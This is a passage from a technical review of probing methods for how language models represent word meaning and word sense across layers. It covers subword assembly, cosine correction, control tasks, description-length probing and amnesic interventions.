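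Next they ran the model on "err" and "or" but replaced one component's output at "or" with its output from the run on "poor". If that component carries the information about the first piece, the final state should move towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, replacing the attention output in the second layer closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. (Busigin and Pinter call it Layer 1 because they count from zero.) In pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", replacing the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while replacing the feed-forward network's output closed 53%. Attention evidently brings in the first piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last.

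An earlier account, *From Tokens to Words* (2024), describes the second step as looking the word up in an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter argue against a lookup because the result improved smoothly as they scaled the feed-forward output from zero to its normal strength. That seems weak evidence, since gradually scaling a looked-up vector would also have a gradual effect.

Two-piece words were mostly complete by the third of Llama 2's 32 layers and six-piece words by the seventh. Across twelve language models, the process took 1 to 5 layers in those that encode positions by rotation, as Llama does, and 5 to 10 in those that learn a vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. So for split words, some of the rise in a layer curve over the lowest layers may come from assembling the word rather than adding context, much as in the translation encoders that read single characters. The experiment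 covers only words that also exist as a single piece, which excludes the rare words and names that tokenizers split in practice, because they have no intact vector to compare with.

### The word alone or in many sentences

Some tests need one vector per word instead of one per occurrence. Bommasani and colleagues compared vectors made by feeding the model the word by itself with vectors averaged over many sentences containing the word. The averaged vectors did much better on four collections of human similarity ratings.

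Averaging a word's vectors over more sentences can also change which layer works best. On one collection, the best layer of the 24-layer BERT went from 1 to 6 to 15 as the total number of sentences grew from 100,000 to 500,000 to a million, or from roughly 50 to 500 per word. On the other three collections, it moved by at most one layer. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the shift to the later layers, where a word's vectors vary more from sentence to sentence, so averaging helps more.

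A simple model shows how far this explanation goes. Let $B$ be the variance between the mean vectors of different words and $W$ the variance among the uses of one word. If the sentences are independent, the share of variance that belongs to the word after averaging over $n$ of them is

$$\frac{B}{B + W/n}$$

Suppose two layers both have a $B$ of 1, but $W$ is 1 in the lower layer and 9 in the upper one. With one sentence, the share is 50% in the lower layer and 10% in the upper. With 50 sentences, the shares are 98% and 85%. Averaging closes most of the gap, but for the upper layer to score higher than the lower one, its word means must also fit the human ratings better.

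Averaging a word's vectors over all its sentences removes the information needed for word sense disambiguation, because every occurrence gets the same vector. If 40 of 50 sentences use "bank" for money and 10 use it for a river, that vector is four fifths of the average money vector plus one fifth of the average river vector. Averaging only over uses of a single sense, as nearest-neighbour probes do to build their reference vectors, avoids this problem.

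Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, tested both methods on BERT models in six languages. Averaging over 100 sentences was only marginally better than averaging over 10. Including the markers that BERT adds before and after the text made the vectors worse. With isolated words, the average of the layers up to the sixth correlated at 0.56 with human similarity ratings, compared with only 0.22 for the average of the top six layers. Vulić and colleagues conclude that general word meaning is concentrated in the lower layers. But they measured similarity with uncorrected cosines, which can make the upper layers look worse than they are.

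### A direction that all vectors share

Suppose that a layer represents two uses of "bank" for a river as $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$, and two uses for money as $(-1, 0.5)$ and $(-1, -0.5)$. Now give all four vectors the same third number. It contains no information about the sense, but it changes every cosine:

| Third number | Average cosine, same sense | Average cosine, different senses |
|---|---|---|
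| 0 | 0.60 | −0.80 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.98 |

A Word-in-Context probe with a threshold of 0.95 would classify every pair correctly in the second row, but would label every pair "same meaning" in the third. The mean of the four vectors is $(0, 0, 5)$ in the second row and $(0, 0, 10)$ in the third. Subtracting the mean from each vector restores the first row exactly in both cases.

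In real networks the shared part often grows with depth. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the length of the mean vector in GPT-2 grows from 35 to 379. A word's own average typically lies about 0.8 of that length from the mean in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 in the last. If the words' deviations from the mean are unrelated to each other, the cosine between different words is about 0.6 in the early and middle layers and 0.9 in the last. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) finds that the mean's share generally grows with depth in six models. Reading direction can also matter. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that a small Llama model's vectors became more alike in every layer when researchers let it attend in both directions.

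The shared part also interacts with averaging. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each vector as a shared vector $\mu$ plus independent noise. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the noise's expected squared length to that of $\mu$, the expected cosine between an average of $m$ vectors and an average of $n$ others is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\,\sqrt{1+\rho/n}}$$

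With $\rho = 1$, two single vectors have a cosine of 0.5, two averages of two vectors have 0.67, and two averages of three have 0.75, regardless of meaning. Mitra and Kumar tested this on whole texts and programs. The effect may be smaller for words, because the pieces of one word are not independent. Still, words with more pieces could look more alike just because more vectors are averaged.

Subtracting the mean is not always enough. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that between one and five of a vector's 768 numbers dominate the cosine in the later layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In BERT's layer 11, one number accounts for 88% of the average cosine between random words. Cosines computed without it explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones.

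The nearest-neighbour probe of *LMMS Reloaded* scored best on word senses at this layer, even though one number in the vector dominates the cosines. The two results are compatible if that number hardly varies between uses of the same word. Timkey and van Schijndel observed that the dominant numbers respond mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text, neither of which usually distinguishes the senses of "bank".

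Some of these numbers have a large variance as well as a large mean, and subtracting the mean does not change the variance. Suppose the vectors after subtraction are $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -5)$ for one sense and $(-1, 5)$ and $(-1, -5)$ for the other, where the second number is unrelated to sense. Then $(1, 5)$ has a cosine of −0.92 with the other use of its own sense and 0.92 with a use of the wrong one. Standardising also divides each number by its standard deviation, which changes both cosines to 0, so the comparison depends on the rest of the vector.

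Timkey and van Schijndel compared the corrections on the same four collections of similarity ratings that Bommasani and colleagues used, averaging each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. With standardised vectors, the later layers matched human ratings at least as well as the middle ones. The decline towards the top layers in earlier studies therefore came largely from the use of cosine similarity. This result concerns general word meaning, but standardising also changed which layer of Llama 2 scored highest on meaning in context.

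*IsoScore* (2021) points out that subtracting the mean vector brings the average cosine close to zero however the points lie, so a value near zero after this correction does not show that the vectors are well spread. The correction matters less for trained linear probes, because subtracting the same vector from every input shifts the probe's output by a constant, which the probe's constant term can cancel.

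### Fifty-eight word properties in ten models

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) ran such probes on vectors from three extraction methods, using 9,966 English words and 58 properties from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. The properties included a word's frequency, the age at which people learn it, how concrete or pleasant it seems, how strongly people associate it with smell or hand movements, and how fast they recognise it.

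The five encoders were BERT-large, RoBERTa-large, DeBERTa-v3-large, BGE-M3 and Jina-v3, all with 24 layers. The five decoders were Mistral-24B, Phi-4, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, with 24 to 64 layers. The isolated method gave the model the word alone. The template method placed the word in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?" The averaged method averaged the word's vectors across 50 sentences from web text. All three methods averaged the vectors of a word's subword tokens.

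For each property, model, layer and method, Tikhomirova and Wulff fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear probe that predicts numerical targets and penalises large weights. They trained and tested on random sets of 4,000 words, with five-fold cross-validation and ten repetitions. The score was $R^2$, the share of the variance in unseen words that the probe explains, which falls below zero if the probe does worse than predicting the mean. They subtracted the score on shuffled values to get selectivity.

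Putting the word in context, by either method, raised median selectivity by 0.112 and helped with every property. The averaged method did somewhat better than the template. Isolated words gave more uneven curves with later peaks, while the contextual methods gave flatter curves that stayed at 80 to 90% of the maximum through much of the network. Tikhomirova and Wulff warn that results differ about as much between methods as between models.

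They take the gain as a sign that these properties become easy to read only in context. In the decoders, position may explain some of the gain. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the vectors of two words in first position have an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 in other positions. An isolated word is in first position unless the software adds an opening marker. Putting the same uninformative words before every isolated word would separate the effect of position from that of context.

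By selectivity, the final layer was not the best for any property in any model. The upper layers as a group look different depending on the score:

| Last fifth of the layers | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of best layers, selectivity | 7.41% | 0.86% |
| Share of best layers, raw $R^2$ | 29.66% | 0.52% |
| Average drop from the best layer, selectivity | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| Average drop from the best layer, raw $R^2$ | 0.027 | 0.051 |

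If the best layers were spread evenly, each fifth of the network would contain 20% of them. In decoders, the upper layers contain far less than that by both scores. In encoders, they contain less than 20% by selectivity but more than 20% by raw $R^2$. This can happen because the shuffled scores were always negative, between −0.58 and −0.01, so subtracting them raises some layers' scores more than others. For example, a middle layer with a raw score of 0.50 and a shuffled score of −0.20 has a selectivity of 0.70, while an upper layer with 0.52 and −0.10 has a selectivity of only 0.62, although it predicts the real values better. The upper layers' low share in encoders therefore depends partly on which score is used.

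The order in which properties appear was more stable. Tikhomirova and Wulff summarised each curve by its centre of mass, which is the average relative depth of the layers, with each layer weighted by how far its selectivity exceeds that of the worst layer. With averaged vectors, frequency came early, and emotional tone and concreteness came later. The rank correlation between any two models was above 0.30, and between two encoders or two decoders it reached more than 0.70. This agreement held without the properties that come from word counts. But a nearly flat curve has its centre of mass near the middle, so models can agree on the order even if the properties lie only a few layers apart.

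Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, found a larger shift between methods in eight decoders trained to follow instructions. They repeatedly had each model pick, from 16 words, the two most related to a cue, and used its choices to calculate how similar it treated 5,000 nouns as being. They then looked for the layer whose cosines, after subtracting the mean, best matched those similarities. The match peaked at about 30% of the depth with the template question and two similar prompts, and at about 72% with averages over 50 sentences. In a 32-layer model, those depths correspond to layers 10 and 23.

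Here the template vectors matched the models' choices better than the averaged vectors did, the reverse of Tikhomirova and Wulff's result. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging mixes senses and topics. The results may also differ because the models made their choices in a short prompt that resembles the template, whereas most of the 58 properties come from people's ratings and reactions.

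Neither study tests word sense in a sentence. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's data, "bank" has one concreteness rating, regardless of which sense the raters had in mind, and each method gives it one vector per layer. A layer could predict that rating perfectly and still fail to distinguish a river bank from a savings bank. Their results matter for WSD mainly because they show that the extraction method can change the shape of a layer-by-layer curve. To test whether this also happens with word senses, researchers would have to keep a separate vector for the word in each sentence and vary only how they merge the subword pieces and correct the cosines.

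## The probe: size, training data and scoring

Two researchers can extract the same vectors and still publish different layer curves if they choose different probes, numbers of training examples or scores. The best-documented case is part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, where the first layer does slightly better than the second on accuracy, clearly worse on selectivity, and better again on description length.

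### Nearest-neighbour, linear and multilayer probes

Since the length of a word's vector $h$ does not affect the ranking, a nearest-neighbour probe based on cosine similarity picks the sense $s$ whose average vector $c_s$ gives the largest value of

$$h \cdot \frac{c_s}{\lVert c_s \rVert}$$

This is a linear probe with untrained weights. The rows of its matrix $W$ are the average vectors scaled to length 1, and its constant $b$ is zero. Training a linear probe means searching over all values of $W$ and $b$. A multilayer probe adds intermediate numbers, called hidden units, and with enough of them it can do everything a linear probe can.

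A drop in score between two layers therefore means something different for each kind of probe. If only the nearest-neighbour score drops, differences unrelated to sense may have grown large enough to dominate the cosine. If a linear probe with plenty of training data also does worse, no weighting of the vector's numbers separates the senses as well as before. If a multilayer probe does worse too, the pattern that separates the senses is harder to learn from the available examples, even with a flexible classifier.

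The matrix that Coenen and colleagues trained for BERT is more flexible than a nearest-neighbour probe but less flexible than a linear one. It can strengthen or weaken directions in the vector, but the same matrix is applied to every word. Its larger gains in the early layers suggest that cosine similarity weights some directions badly there.

ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe for 45 part-of-speech tags has about 46,000 weights. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has over a million weights, more than the roughly 950,000 words in the usual training set, so it has ample room to memorise the training data.

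### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* measures how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word a random tag, drawn according to how common the real tags are, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. A probe can solve this control task only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. These are the accuracies for ELMo's first layer, with selectivity as the difference between them:

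| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so nearly all of its extra capacity is used for memorising. Cutting the layer to 10 units barely lowers the score on the real tags. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn grammatical patterns than to memorise thousands of words. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, is the most popular way to limit memorising, but it did not reliably reduce it in multilayer probes.

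Li and Subramani found a similar difference in 25 newer models. Their multilayer probes had only 64 hidden units but were still less selective on average than linear probes, for both a word's inflection and its lexeme.

Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's two layers. As a baseline, they also passed ELMo's embeddings through a recurrent network with random weights:

| Vectors | Linear, accuracy | Linear, selectivity | One hidden layer, accuracy | One hidden layer, selectivity |
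|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, layer 2 is 0.6 points worse than layer 1 on accuracy but 5.4 points better on selectivity. Selectivity is higher only because accuracy on the random tags drops from 71.2 to 65.2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity, a strong clue to a word's tag, is easier to read in layer 1, and they do not conclude that layer 2 represents parts of speech better. Kunz and Kuhlmann's results fit their explanation, since those probes also identified the word itself less accurately in layer 2.

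Selectivity therefore tends to favour higher layers wherever word identity fades with depth. If accuracy on the real labels stays at 90% while accuracy on the random ones falls from 80% to 50%, selectivity rises from 10 to 40 points, even though the property is no easier to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the property. The ELMo result supports a narrower use, as a check on how much a probe can memorise. Studies that compare layers should report both accuracies, because the difference alone doesn't show which one changed.

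The original control task does not work for a probe trained on the senses of a single word, because every "bank" would get the same random label and the probe would score 100% at every layer. A control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) would be easy to adapt. The paper trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so the control shuffles the real labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the paper's main analysis beat this control.

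For word sense, one could shuffle the labels among the occurrences of each word. If 80% of the uses of "bank" are financial, 80% of the shuffled labels would be too, and a probe could learn little more from them than which sense is most common. Selectivity would measure what context adds. Occurrences from the same sentence should share a shuffled label, to detect probes that only recognise sentences.

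### Whether a stronger probe is a better one

Pimentel and colleagues object to limiting the probe at all. Let $T$ be the label, $R$ the word's vector and $H(T)$ the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector. A probe's average log loss, $H_q(T \mid R)$, can never be lower than the uncertainty that really remains once the vector is known. The probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the two:

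$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A better probe gives a bound closer to the true value, so on this argument researchers should always use the strongest probe available. Pimentel and colleagues also see nothing wrong with memorising, since knowing a language includes remembering individual words. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly.

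By this argument, a perfect probe would score the same at every layer above the embeddings, and the layer curve would be flat. Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from perfect. They trained multilayer probes to tag parts of speech in eleven languages, using vectors from multilingual BERT and from fastText, which ignores context, and tried 50 configurations for each estimate. Of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech in English, 0.23 remained with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Finnish, however, 0.25 bits remained with BERT and 0.19 with fastText, and BERT did worse in six of the eleven languages. In theory this cannot happen, because BERT's vector identifies the word and so contains everything that fastText's vector does. Pimentel and colleagues blame the limited training data, so even their strongest probes partly measured how hard the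 information was to extract.

This supports the reply that probes should measure how easily information can be read from a representation. Pimentel and colleagues accept that goal but warn that the number of layers in a probe doesn't define ease, because a single hidden layer can approximate any function if it has enough units.

Information that is easier for a probe to read can also be easier for the network to use. An attention head computes its queries, keys and values by multiplying the vectors by matrices, so it can extract in one step what a linear probe can read. The network may need several more layers to use information that only a large multilayer probe can extract.

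### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that includes the effort of learning. The score is the number of bits that a sender who has the vectors and their labels needs to transmit all the labels to a receiver who has only the vectors. If the vectors make the labels easy to predict, few bits are enough.

In the version called the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue. If $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after block $i$, $S$ the number of blocks and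 $p_i$ the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $x$ stands for the vectors and $y$ for the labels.

Suppose there are 80 sentences with "bank", half of them about rivers and half about money. Probes on layers A and B both reach 95% accuracy after training on all 80, but the probe on layer A learns faster. Assume also that each probe's confidence matches its accuracy, so that a probe with 80% accuracy gives its chosen sense a probability of 0.8:

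| Labels already sent | Labels in next block | Accuracy, layer A | Bits, layer A | Accuracy, layer B | Bits, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 10.0 | – | 10.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 80% | 7.2 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 90% | 9.4 | 60% | 19.4 |
| 40 | 40 | 95% | 11.5 | 80% | 28.9 |
| 80 | none | 95% | – | 95% | – |

Sending every label takes 38 bits with a probe on layer A and 68 bits with a probe on layer B, compared with 80 bits without a probe. The two layers have the same final accuracy.

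The amount of training data can also change an ordinary accuracy curve. In this example, a study would report a 30-point gap between these layers with 20 training sentences but no gap with 80. Probes trained on very few sentences, such as Marvin and Koehn's, may therefore rank layers by how quickly a probe learns from them.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the online code in thousands of bits:

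| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

Layer 1 has the shortest code for the real tags, about a sixth shorter than layer 2's. Selectivity is again higher at layer 2, at 7.9 against 5.6 at layer 1. At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags is much longer because the probe needs far more examples to learn them.

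A second version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe as well as those needed for the labels. During training, it also removes units the probe doesn't need. At layer 1, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Layer 1 again has the shorter code, at 85,000 bits against 103,000.

Code length was also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, accuracy was 97.48 at layer 1 and 97.31 at layer 2. With another, it was 97.38 and 97.48, which reverses the order. The order of the layers by code length was the same for all five seeds.

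Voita and Titov say that the two codes agree in their results, but the codes rank layers 1 and 2 differently on two tasks closer to word meaning, so description length does not settle which layer is better for those tasks. The tasks are naming the type of an entity, such as a place or an organisation, and classifying how two words in a sentence are related. The variational code is shorter at layer 1 for both (27,000 bits against 30,000 at layer 2 for entity types, and 8,000 against 8,400 for relations). The online code is slightly shorter at layer 2 (26,000 against 27,000 at layer 1 for entity types, and 8,600 against 8,800 for relations), where accuracy is also higher.

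This score also depends on the amount of data. If the "bank" example had another 10,000 sentences, each layer would need about 2,860 more bits, because both probes have already reached 95% accuracy. The difference would still be 30 bits, but that would be only about 1% of the total. With enough data, learning speed has little effect on the relative difference, and the comparison depends mainly on how well the probes predict at the end.

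Fayyaz and colleagues used the online code on every layer of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. They report compression, which is the length of the code without a probe divided by its length with one. In all three models, compression starts low, peaks in the middle or deeper layers, and declines towards the last. Their five tasks include entity types and relations between words, but not word sense disambiguation.

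### Reducing a curve to one number

Researchers often summarise a curve by its best layer, by the gain at each layer or by an average layer number. In this invented example, a network with six layers gives these scores for word sense:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 60 | 80 | 81 | 82 | 84 | 85 | 84 |
| Gain over the layer below | – | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

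The best layer is 5, but the largest gain comes at layer 1. Averaging the layer numbers, weighted by gain, gives 1.3. Weighting them by score instead gives 3.2, close to the 3 that a completely flat curve would give. A reader could cite the best layer as evidence that meaning builds up with depth, the gains as evidence that layers above the first add little, or the drop at the end as evidence that meaning fades near the top.

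Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, made average layers popular. They tested the 24-layer BERT on eight tasks, from part-of-speech tagging to deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. In one method, the probe reads a weighted sum of all the layers and learns the weights $s^{(\ell)}$, which add up to one, during training. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

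$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s^{(\ell)}$$

The other method trains a series of probes, each of which may use all the layers up to $\ell$. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement when layer $\ell$ becomes available, the expected layer is

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

This is roughly the layer at which the probe first gets an example right, leaving out examples that layer 0 already solves. Tenney and colleagues report that both methods put the tasks in the traditional order of language processing: parts of speech, then phrases and grammatical relations, then who did what to whom, then coreference.

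For many tasks, however, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain that the probes can solve many examples early from shallow clues but need more layers for hard ones. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", for instance, the probes on the 12-layer BERT first label "toronto" as a place. They relabel it as an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying it as the thing that got "smoked".

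Fayyaz and colleagues pointed out that a layer's learned weight depends partly on the length of its vectors. A layer whose vectors are a tenth as long as the others' needs ten times the weight to contribute equally to the sum. XLNet's embedding layer has much shorter vectors than its other layers, so a large weight on it doesn't necessarily mean that it contains much information. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore weight each layer by its compression instead.

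The expected layer can also fall outside the encoder's range of layers when some gains are negative. For example, gains of 10 at layer 1 and −9 at layer 2 give $(10 - 18)/1 = -8$. Tenney and colleagues sometimes saw scores drop when they added the last one or two layers.

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) tested whether the published figures support the traditional pipeline order of tasks. Across the eight tasks, the expected layer correlates very strongly with this order (0.93), but the centre of gravity correlates only weakly (0.32). The largest gain from a single layer comes within the first four layers for every task, and at layer 1 for six of the eight. They conclude that the evidence for a pipeline is inconclusive, and that BERT could equally well hold different kinds of information side by side throughout its layers.

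They also call it a fallacy to average layer numbers, because the numbers only give an order. That seems too strict, since layer numbers do count processing steps. But an average hides how the gains are spread across layers. If half the gain comes at layer 1 and half at layer 23, the expected layer is 12, even though layer 12 contributed no gain.

Their own probe learns separately for each sentence which layers and words to rely on. They ran it on the 12-layer BERT with 20 random seeds and ten tasks. The layer with the highest weight varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 layers depending on the task. For detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the standard deviation was 2.16 with one seed and 0.78 with another. The choice of word was much steadier. For example, the probe relied on the verb to identify the tense.

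The probing method can also change the order in which tasks appear across the layers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reproduced the traditional order on GPT-2 with a multilayer probe, but another method placed semantic roles, phrases and coreference in lower layers than parts of speech. A best layer or an average layer is therefore hard to interpret without the full curve across layers, results from several random seeds and the name of the probe.

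### Information that the network uses

Any probe can find information that the network never uses. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the output changes.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from BERT's hidden states by training a linear classifier to read the property, deleting the directions the classifier relies on, and repeating this until linear classifiers fail. It then runs the remaining layers as usual and measures how much worse BERT predicts words than it does when random directions are deleted instead.

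Linear probes identified parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer of BERT. Removing this information hurt BERT's word predictions most at layer 11 when no words were masked, but most around layer 3 and at layer 12 when the word to be predicted was masked. Probe accuracy can therefore be nearly the same across layers even when the network depends on the information much more at some layers than at others.

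The result for entity types bears more directly on word meaning, because entity types distinguish Toronto the city from Toronto the team. The last layers mattered much more than the earlier ones, and removing entity-type information at layer 11 lowered word-prediction accuracy by 31 points.

BERT may still use entity types in its lower layers. After an early deletion, later layers can rebuild the property from the rest of the sentence, while a deletion at layer 11 leaves only one layer to do so. The method may also delete other information that lies in the same directions, such as the word's identity.

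Another approach adds information instead of removing it. Li and Subramani took the difference between the average vectors of two inflections, such as "-ed" and "-ing" forms, and added it to the vector of a word like "jumped". In most models, their probe then changed its answer. But a linear probe with weights $w$ gives the changed vector a score of

$$w \cdot (h + \lambda v) = w \cdot h + \lambda \, w \cdot v$$

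where $v$ is the added difference and $\lambda$ its strength. If $w$ and $v$ point in similar directions, a large enough $\lambda$ will change the answer whether or not the network uses that direction. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they did not measure the effect on the models' own output. They cite a 2022 study by Lasri and co-authors that gives better evidence for a related feature. It found that BERT relies on a linear encoding of singular and plural to make verbs agree with their subjects.

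In the closest experiment on word sense, Scott and colleagues swapped an ambiguous word's vector between two sentences. They replaced the whole vector, including its information about grammar and topic, so the experiment cannot show that the difference in sense caused the change in the model's predictions.
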